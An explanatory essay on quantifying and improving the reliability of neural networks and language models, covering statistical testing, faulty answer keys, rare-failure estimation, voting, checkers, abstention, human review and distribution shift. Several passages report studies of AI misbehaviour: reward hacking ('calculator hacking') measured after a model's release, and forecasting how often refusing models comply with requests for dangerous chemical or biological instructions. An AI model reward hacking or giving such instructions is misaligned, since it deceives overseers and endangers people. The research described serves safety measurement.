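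Those reasons have to come from other evidence. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler call for formal proof and for designs simple enough to allow it. The system should have few interacting components, and it should be easy to model how their failures affect one another. Engineers can then measure how often the hardware breaks and use proofs to rule out design mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence from good engineering practice and from models of a system's structure. They thought that combining several kinds of evidence could justify a stronger claim, but not one as strong as the most critical software needs. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

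Safety standards have not resolved the difficulty. IEC 61508, which defines the safety integrity levels, highly recommends statistical testing for software at the strictest level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Other evidence is harder to find for neural networks. A proof needs an exact statement of what the system should do, and nobody can write one for recognising a pedestrian in a picture. Knowing how many faults the developers have fixed doesn't help much either. Zhao describes a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents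 0.2.

Three nines is still possible to verify. A language model can answer 3,000 short questions in minutes, and judging the answers takes most of the effort. If an expert needs an hour for each one, the judging takes about a year and a half of full-time work. The argument from 1993 applies to systems that need many more nines, or whose trials are slow or dangerous.

### Wrong answer keys

A test with errors in its answer key can fail to show that a system has three nines, however many questions it has. Suppose 1% of the answers in the key to a 10,000-question test are wrong. A perfect system answers every question correctly, but the scoring program marks 100 of its answers wrong, so the system appears to have only two nines.

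| True failure rate | True nines | Answers marked wrong | Measured nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 199 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 110 | 1.96 |
| 0.01% | 4 | 101 | 2.0 |
| 0 | No limit | 100 | 2.0 |

The table assumes that the system never matches the key's wrong answers. Going from two nines to three raises the score from 98.0% to 98.9%, and going from three to four adds less than 0.1 percentage points. The rule of three becomes useless, since even a perfect system has almost no chance of completing 3,000 trials with no recorded errors. A score of 99.5% is suspicious, because the system must have reproduced at least 50 of the 100 wrong answers, perhaps by memorising the test.

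Real test sets are often worse than this. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that, on average, at least 3.3% of examples in ten widely used test sets were mislabeled, as were at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photos. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 faulty tasks from the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. If every fault made the scoring reject correct work, a perfect agent would score 52% on the full set. Faulty tasks are also one reason METR publishes no 99% time horizon.

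A reviewer can save work in correcting the key by starting with the answers that the scoring program rejected. In the row for a true failure rate of 0.1%, that means reading 110 answers to find 100 errors in the key and ten real failures. This shortcut misses mistakes that the system and the key share, which may be common if both reflect the same popular misconception.

Joshua Vendrow and colleagues corrected several benchmarks in this way to find out whether the remaining errors came from the models. Kim and colleagues cite their result for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where OpenAI's o1 still failed on around 0.1% of the questions after the corrections. The corrected test can reveal real failures, but it is too small to establish three nines. It has only about 1,300 questions, so 0.1% is one or two mistakes, and even a single mistake leaves a 95% upper bound of nearly 0.4%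 on the error rate.

### Finding rare failures faster

Testers can save many trials by looking where failures are likely and then correcting for having done so. Suppose 1% of inputs are of a risky kind, and a tester makes them 50% of the test. They are now 50 times as common as in use, so the tester counts each failure among them as one fiftieth of a failure. This is importance sampling. If $P(x)$ is how often input $x$ occurs in use, $Q(x)$ is how often it occurs in the test, and $f(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ test inputs is

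$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}.$$

Kim and colleagues tried this on school mathematics problems, generating about 100,000 versions of each by changing names and numbers. The failures were highly concentrated. In a problem about juggling, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b came in versions where 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In one, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. The researchers' program began with random versions, noted which values appeared in failures, and then chose those values more often.

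At best, this gave the same precision as random testing with 156 times fewer runs. Most savings were much smaller, often two- to tenfold. The method could also distinguish between models that all exceeded 99.9%. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%. These figures are for a majority vote among 16 answers, which removes random slips and leaves the failures more concentrated. The method also has to find some failures before it can direct its search. For models that never failed in a million runs, Kim and colleagues could report only an upper bound of 0.00053%, at 99% confidence.

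### Estimating failures nobody has seen

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that might work even when a search finds no failures. The task was to estimate how often each of three tiny language models would choose a particular next token when given random inputs, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. To learn the true frequencies, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then picked tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few to expect the chosen token to appear even once.

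Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs likely to produce the token. Another took the numbers inside the model just before it chooses its output and split each input's set into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined the first part from every input with the second part from every other input. That turned 65,000 real cases into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which could produce the rare token even if no real case had.

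Importance sampling worked best, followed by the recombining method, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still thought the recombining method was worth developing because it doesn't depend on finding an input that fails. For example, if a model scrambled its inputs as thoroughly as a cryptographic code, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate.

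Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, later tested both approaches on the same models and inputs and found serious weaknesses. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and gave an estimate of zero. The recombining method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, because uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted each method's estimates using the true frequencies before scoring them, and those frequencies would be unknown in practice.

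Parulekar and Liu proposed splitting a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of cases pass a first threshold on the way to the rare output, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on, then one case in 100,000 passes the fifth. The tester never has to estimate a probability smaller than a tenth. Their method had less bias than the recombining method, but its errors varied more from token to token. When underestimates were penalized heavily, the recombining method could be the better choice because it tended to overestimate. Nobody has shown that these methods give accurate estimates for complex failures in large models.

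### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict rare failures by measuring how close a model comes to failing. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of complying, which they call the request's elicitation probability. Testers can measure it by sampling many answers or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to words. Jones and colleagues measure it for a few hundred requests and then estimate how high it will be for the worst request among many thousands.

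Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that one request in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that covers record floods and similar events, suggests that for large $n$

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b, \qquad \psi_n = -\ln(-\ln p_n).$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest values in the test and extend the line. If $b$ stays fixed, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the number of nines on the worst request by the same fraction. Suppose the model has four nines on the worst of 100 requests and three on the worst of 1,000. The fraction is then three quarters, so the forecast is 2.25 nines on the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.7 on the worst of 100,000. On that last request, the model would comply about 2% of the time.

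The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

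Most of those experiments used the probability of one exact answer as a stand-in for harm, but a model can describe the same recipe in many ways. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of any harmful answer using fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected its answers, and used importance sampling to correct for the change. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They report that these estimates also predicted average and worst-case harm on requests they had not tested.

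The same experiments show how little a single answer reveals. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, but it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several powers of ten.

### Checking forecasts against real use

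OpenAI has compared predicted failure rates with actual rates after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then counted them again in real conversations after the new model was released. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

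The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. The simulation gave 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies (4.8 nines), but the actual rate was 35.2 (3.5 nines). Most of the large errors arose because the simulation didn't fully reproduce the conditions of real use, such as the tools available to the model. If those conditions had matched, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. On average, the predictions were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they were better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed noticeably.

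Even a mathematically sound estimate depends on the choice of inputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used a series of thresholds to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long replies, with as few as 200 runs. A program used random numbers to pick the tokens in each prompt from another model's vocabulary, and a different vocabulary could give a very different probability. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that the results are for comparing models under the same conditions, and don't estimate how often such long replies occur in use.

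An ordinary accuracy score has the same limitation. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Doing well on one measure of reliability is also poor evidence of doing well on others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a Stanford study of more than 500 image-recognition models in which most changes to training improved only one of five measures, but starting from a model already trained on broad data improved several.

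A bound from the rule of three therefore holds only for the distribution the test cases were drawn from. Suppose a system always fails on one kind of input, which makes up one in 10,000 cases, and never fails otherwise. It has four nines, and a test of 3,000 cases has a 74% chance of containing no input of that kind. If the test contains none, the developer will see no failures and correctly conclude that the system has at least three nines. If that kind of input later grows to 5% of cases, the system's reliability will fall to 95%, or 1.3 nines.

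## Can a system be more reliable than the model inside it?

A system can be much more reliable than the model inside it if something else catches the model's mistakes. Engineers have long built dependable machines from parts that sometimes fail, such as by running three computers and following any two that agree. With neural networks, developers can take a vote among several answers, check a long job step by step, run each answer through a separate checker, or let the system decline cases it is likely to get wrong. How much reliability improves depends mostly on whether the part that does the checking makes the same mistakes as the model.

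### Voting

Suppose three models each get 1% of questions wrong, and the system goes with the majority. If the models fail independently, and any two that fail give the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 3e^2 - 2e^3,$$

where $e$ is the error rate of one model. For $e = 0.01$ this is about 0.03%, so three models with two nines each make a system with 3.5. The table also shows what happens if all the models share 30% of their errors.

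| Models voting | Failure rate if errors are independent | Failure rate if the models share 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% (2 nines) | 1% (2 nines) |
| 3 | 0.03% (3.5 nines) | 0.31% (2.5 nines) |
| 5 | 0.001% (5 nines) | 0.30% (2.5 nines) |
| 7 | 0.00003% (6.5 nines) | 0.30% (2.5 nines) |

When errors are independent, every two extra models add 1.5 nines. This takes far fewer resources than training, where a single nine can require 100 times as much data. If the models share errors, they all fail together on 0.3% of questions, and extra votes can't correct those failures. This is a common-cause failure, like the 1,000 hospitals that all lose the same diagnostic model on the same day.

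Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure, 87%. A vote among its 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but that answer often lost the vote.

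Voting can't help when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on the same 17. No vote among those models could therefore score above 94.8%, although some of the 17 may be errors in the answer key. Chen also tried graduate-level science questions in two formats. When the models wrote their own answers, all of them failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. When they chose from a list, there was no question that they all got wrong, probably because at least one model would pick the right option by luck. One lucky guess doesn't win a vote, so the multiple-choice result makes voting look more promising than it is.

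Weak models can also outvote a strong one. In Chen's tests, a three-model vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than its best member on hard questions, and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. But among models of similar quality, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best model by about 2.7 points. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found that groups chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, mostly by small margins.

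Software engineers ran into the same problem decades ago. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a program to the same missile-defence specification, then ran the programs on a million random cases. The programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification called for the smallest circle that contains three points, but they used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

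Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million cases from 387 for a single program to 131, an improvement from 3.4 nines to 3.9. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one per million. Over half of the failures came from one bad program, which any two good ones could outvote, so finding and discarding it would have achieved much of the gain. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the success rate from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all the programs, the share was below 30%.

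### Checking every step

Voting on the final result doesn't help on a long task, because almost every attempt will contain a mistake somewhere. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote on each step instead. The task is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. Leading models of the time could write out a whole solution for five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero with a few more.

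The researchers' system made a fresh request to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each request contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position. The system kept asking until one reply had $k$ more votes than any other. If the right reply has probability $p$, and a single wrong reply accounts for the rest, the right one wins with probability

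$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}.$$

When $p$ is close to 1, requiring a lead of $k$ votes multiplies the number of nines by about $k$. The model made a mistake on roughly one move in 1,000, so a lead of three should reduce that to one in a billion. The system would then have a 99.9% chance of completing a million moves without a mistake, compared with practically no chance without voting. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

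This took at least three requests per move, or over three million in total. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at this error rate a job 1,000 times longer would need just one more vote per step. With a learning-curve exponent of 0.5, gaining the same six nines per step through training would take a trillion times as much data.

The calculation assumes that repeated answers to the same step fail independently. That was nearly true here, but for no apparent reason a few steps were much harder for the model than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. Discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it left fewer steps on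 which the first two votes were both wrong.

If the model is more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the right one, voting lowers accuracy. At $p = 0.4$, the right answer wins a vote that requires a lead of three only 23% of the time, and one such step is enough to make the whole task fail. Developers may prevent some of these errors by describing the step differently. In the Checkers Jumping puzzle, *LEAD* (2026) traces most mistakes to models losing track of long rows of same-coloured checkers, and suggests giving each checker its own label, as the Hanoi prompts do for disks.

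The method also needs a job that divides into small steps, each with a right answer that the model can work out from a short description. Hanoi is ideal because the positions of the disks describe the situation completely. It is also so regular that a few lines of ordinary code can solve it, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, and they gave the model the strategy, so it only had to carry it out. If each request covered several moves, the cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per request, because long sequences of answers rarely match. A business plan is harder to divide up because its early decisions affect everything after them. Two good drafts of the same page will also almost never be identical, so the system would need another way to decide which drafts count as votes for the same answer.

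### Exact checkers

For some work, a program can check an answer with near certainty. In the language Lean, for example, mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check line by line. Suppose a model finds a valid proof on one attempt in ten. Lean rejects the invalid attempts, so the user sees only a valid proof. After 50 independent attempts, there is a 0.5% chance that the model has found no proof, and in that case the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one. With an exact checker, a system can therefore be highly reliable even if the model succeeds only occasionally and its pass^k is very low, as long as its pass@k is high.

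Lean can't check whether the formal statement of a theorem is what the mathematician meant. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists ways in which a translation into Lean can go wrong, such as leaving out an assumption, reversing an implication or weakening the conclusion. The result may be a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The same thing can happen with a proof about software. If an engineer asks for proof that a sorting program always puts its output in order, a program that deletes everything will pass, because an empty list is in order. The engineer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

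*AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a library of Lean proofs in statistical learning theory, reports three wrong statements that passed several rounds of AI review. All three were false as written, so the agent could not prove them. It kept leaving gaps and proposing larger and larger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. A statement that is wrong but provable would not cause these failures, so the error could go unnoticed. *AI4SLT* recommends that a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it. This is far less work than checking the proofs, since a theorem that takes a few lines to state can take many pages to prove.

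### When the checker is another model

Most work has no exact checker, so developers often have one language model check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the simplest version, in which two models judge the same claims. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the chance that both accept a false claim is

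$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two models each accept 1% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both models accept only 0.01% of false claims, so the second model adds two nines of reliability. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 0.31%, and the second model adds only half a nine. Making both models more accurate barely increases that gain if the correlation stays at 0.3, because at low error rates the second model still accepts about 30% of the false claims that the first one accepts.

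Choosing a checker from another company helps only a little, so a more accurate checker is usually a better choice. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on five sets of claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairs from different model families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs within a family. Both models accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time in different-family pairs and 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another kind of classifier, the different-family pairs did slightly worse. The correlation would matter more for models with 1% error rates, but even then the difference would add only about 0.14 nines.

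Adding more checkers soon stops helping too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. A panel can still be useful. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, were also worth about 2.6 votes, but together they outperformed each of the individual judges.

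Using models as checkers also distorts measurements of reliability. Kim and colleagues found in their study of correlated errors that a model used as a judge gives weaker models higher scores than they deserve, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. A developer who measures a failure rate this way will probably get too low a figure.

Some errors that models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about two claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they have certainly made a shared error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

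### Declining to answer

A system can also avoid errors by declining to answer some questions, though this lowers its coverage, the share of cases it answers. In the discussion of alyssavance's post on human reliability, Ivan Vendrov guessed that existing networks could reach six or seven nines on handwritten digits if they answered "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2%. Ash Gray asked how, saying that getting a network to do this meaningfully was still a research problem. Vendrov suggested calibrating the network's confidence and having it decline whenever no digit has at least 90% confidence. Ash Gray agreed that this would probably work for digits but doubted it would work for harder tasks without a lot of engineering for each one.

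Vendrov's guess is plausible but hard to confirm. The best networks get about ten of the 10,000 digits in the standard test wrong, and gwern pointed out that many of those are ambiguous or mislabelled. A network that declined the 20 digits it was least confident about would make no errors if all ten were among them. But by the rule of three, 9,980 correct answers with no errors are only enough to demonstrate about 3.5 nines, and demonstrating six nines would take about three million.

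A 90% threshold is also too low for that target. When a calibrated network's confidence is just over 90%, it is wrong nearly 10% of the time. If even one in 10,000 of the digits it answers is that close to the threshold, the errors on those digits alone limit it to five nines.

Agreement between models can serve as a measure of confidence. Kohli's panel of nine judges was right 72% of the time overall, and 90.9% of the time on the 32% of questions where the judges were unanimous. If the judges had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. A system that gave only the unanimous answers would gain about half a nine and leave about two thirds of the questions unanswered. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk, describes a method that combines several models and abstains when their outputs don't overlap. The method has mathematical guarantees,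 but they hold only if more than half of the models are good.

Abstention works only if confidence is lower on the cases the model gets wrong. Chen had GPT-5 nano answer each question five times and passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 when the answers disagreed too much. This was 12 percentage points more accurate than sending Opus the same number of questions chosen at random. When Chen added noise to the confidence scores until they were little better than chance, the advantage fell to about one point.

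Confidence scores are least dependable on unfamiliar inputs. A typical digit reader scores an image against each of the ten digits, with no score for "not a digit", and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If someone writes a letter B in the box, and it resembles an 8 much more than any other digit, the network may report 99% confidence that it is an 8. The percentages only compare the ten digits with one another, so they don't show how closely the image resembles anything in the training set. Calibration doesn't solve this, because engineers calibrate the scores on familiar examples too. Ash Gray wondered about training networks on noise and abstract shapes as well, labelled as garbage. That should help with similar garbage, but nobody can collect examples of everything that might turn up.

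Gorbett and colleagues measured how much one such warning signal weakens on new material. They trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models had both accepted. Given one false claim and one true one, the detector rated the false one more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claims, but only 64% to 66% of the time on new datasets. Guessing would score 50%. A threshold chosen on familiar inputs can therefore let through many more errors when the inputs change.

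### Human review

Declined cases often go to a person, as when a driverless car asks a remote operator for help, and that person's mistakes count toward the system's error rate. Suppose the digit reader passes 0.2% of digits to a clerk, who misreads 5% of them because they are the confusing ones. The clerk's errors alone amount to 0.01% of all digits, so the whole system is at most 99.99% reliable, even if the network is 99.99999% reliable on the digits it accepts.

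People are useful checkers because their mistakes overlap less than models' do. By Kohli's measure, human judges provided the equivalent of four to six independent votes, depending on the dataset. People and models also tend to find different things difficult, which is why a person could catch the false Lean statements that AI reviewers had missed.

But reviewers have well-known weaknesses. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Another is that people's attention drifts when there is rarely anything to find. If a model has three nines and each output takes a minute to read, a reviewer will read for almost 17 hours, on average, between faults. Improving the model makes faults rarer still, so reviewers may miss a larger share of those that remain.

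A reviewer who stops 99 of every 100 faults adds two nines to the system's reliability, while one who stops 70 adds about half a nine. Owners can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting known faults among the real work, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The planted faults also help keep reviewers alert by giving them something to find. Owners can reduce automation bias by having reviewers write down their own answer before they see the model's, but then the model saves them little time.

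## Why do neural networks fail when their inputs change?

Suppose a model gets 0.1% of familiar inputs wrong. Then its users change a little, so that 2% of its inputs are unfamiliar, and it gets 30% of those wrong. Its overall failure rate becomes

$$0.98 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.30 \approx 0.007,$$

or 0.7%, which is seven times as high as before. The model has gone from three nines to 2.2, although 98% of its inputs are of the same kind as ever.

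The more reliable a model is to begin with, the more it loses. The table applies the same shift to four models.

| Failure rate on familiar inputs | Failure rate after the shift | Increase | Nines before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4% | 1.04 times | 1 and 0.98 |
| 1% | 1.6% | 1.6 times | 2 and 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.70% | 7 times | 3 and 2.2 |
| 0.01% | 0.61% | 61 times | 4 and 2.2 |

After the shift, raising reliability on familiar inputs from 99.9% to 99.99% makes almost no difference, because the unfamiliar inputs alone produce a failure rate of 0.6%. To keep their contribution below 0.1%, no more than one input in 300 could be unfamiliar.

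The table assumes that all four models do equally badly on unfamiliar inputs. Much of the research on distribution shift is about whether models that do better on familiar inputs also do better on unfamiliar ones. If they do, the better models lose less reliability than the table shows.

### What learning theory guarantees

The theory behind ordinary testing assumes that training examples, test cases and future inputs all come from one distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what a developer can still promise when they don't. For yes-or-no questions, and leaving out a term for sampling error, the failure rate of a model $h$ obeys

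$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the model's failure rate on the source distribution $D_S$, where it learned, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is its failure rate on the target distribution $D_T$, where people use it. The middle term measures how different the two sets of inputs are for models of this type. Any two such models disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and the middle term is the largest gap between those fractions across all pairs of models. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of source and target failure rates that any single model of this type can achieve.

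In the example above, two models might agree on every familiar input and disagree on every unfamiliar one, so the middle term can be as large as 2 percentage points. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, the bound allows a failure rate of up to 2.1%, three times the actual 0.7%. The bound would guarantee 99.9% reliability after the shift only if all three terms added up to no more than 0.1%.

Covariate shift affects the middle term. Engineers can estimate this term without knowing the right answers by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If a good classifier does no better than chance, the two sets are similar. If it separates them perfectly, the term can reach its maximum, and the bound doesn't rule out the model being wrong on every new input. Concept shift raises $\lambda$, because no single model can give the right answers both before and after they change.

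### Shortcuts

The bound describes how badly a model could do, but not why real networks so often do badly. One reason is that they learn the wrong rule. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more challenging conditions. For example, a network that recognises cows in a pasture may miss a cow on a beach, because nearly all the cows in its training photos stood on grass. Another network labelled an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep".

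A test can't expose such a rule if its photos come from the same collection as the training photos. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 cow photos contain grass, but only one of every 1,000 other photos does. A program that detects only grass would classify 99.9% of the photos correctly.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of shape. Both rules fit the training pictures perfectly, so the network had no way to determine from the data which one its designers wanted.

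A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals failed in the same way, doing surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess fairly well from how common pneumonia was there. More scans from the same hospitals would not have corrected this. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large and varied datasets usually contain many such shortcuts.

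### Equal scores, different behaviour

Sometimes a network does need a shortcut to reach the highest accuracy on its data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have been based on facts that the photo didn't show, so a network that ignored the ink would have been less accurate on that data.

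D'Amour and colleagues argue that many other failures are due to chance. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, which sets details such as a network's starting weights. On ordinary photos, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photos, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photos barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

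If the training data had led every copy to learn the same bad rule, all 50 should have failed in much the same way. Larger networks trained on far more data did better on the altered photos, but their results also varied much more on those photos than on the ordinary test.

The team found similar differences among ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The calibration of two copies was nearly identical on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different on a fifth. A developer who retrains such a network in exactly the same way could therefore get the same test score but a different failure rate at a clinic with new cameras. Choosing the copy that did best on one unfamiliar test does not fully solve this problem. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that when training is underspecified, a model can do well on such a test by accident.

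### Rebuilding ImageNet's test set

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) measured how much accuracy networks lose under an unintended shift. The researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of things. They took pictures from the same sources as the originals and labelled them by the same procedures, so models should have scored about the same. Instead, ImageNet models lost 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best falling from 83% to 72%, and CIFAR-10 models lost 3 to 15 points.

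The ranking of models hardly changed on the new pictures, and the better models lost fewer points. If the models had lost accuracy because researchers had spent a decade tuning them to the old test sets, the newest ones should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, despite their efforts to match the old ones.

Losing fewer points does not mean keeping more nines, as some of the CIFAR-10 results show.

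| Model | Failure rate, old test | Failure rate, new test | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features (an older method) | 14.4% | 26.9% | 1.9 times |
| ResNet-110 | 6.5% | 14.8% | 2.3 times |
| Wide ResNet | 4.1% | 10.3% | 2.5 times |
| Best model | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 times |

The best model lost only 2.9 points, but its failures almost tripled.

Later work found that much of the drop on ImageNet came from how the researchers had chosen and scored the pictures. Paid online workers had judged whether each candidate picture showed a given object, such as a throne. Models scored 2 points higher than on the original test when Recht and colleagues kept only the pictures that the most workers had accepted, but 12 points lower when they matched the acceptance rates of the original pictures. All the pictures were correctly labelled, so the 14-point difference came from the choice of which ones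 to keep.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the new pictures had been poorly matched to the originals. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so its acceptance rate was a rough estimate, and some of the many unclear candidates were chosen because they got high rates by luck. When 40 workers looked at each picture, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

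Scoring also explains some of the drop in accuracy. Many ImageNet photos show several objects, such as a desk, a laptop and a mouse, but the standard score accepts only one answer. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) finds that, across 315 networks, drops of 6 to 14 points shrink to between 0 and 6 when the score takes every valid label into account. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues checked the labels by hand and still found drops of 5 to 8 points for all their models.

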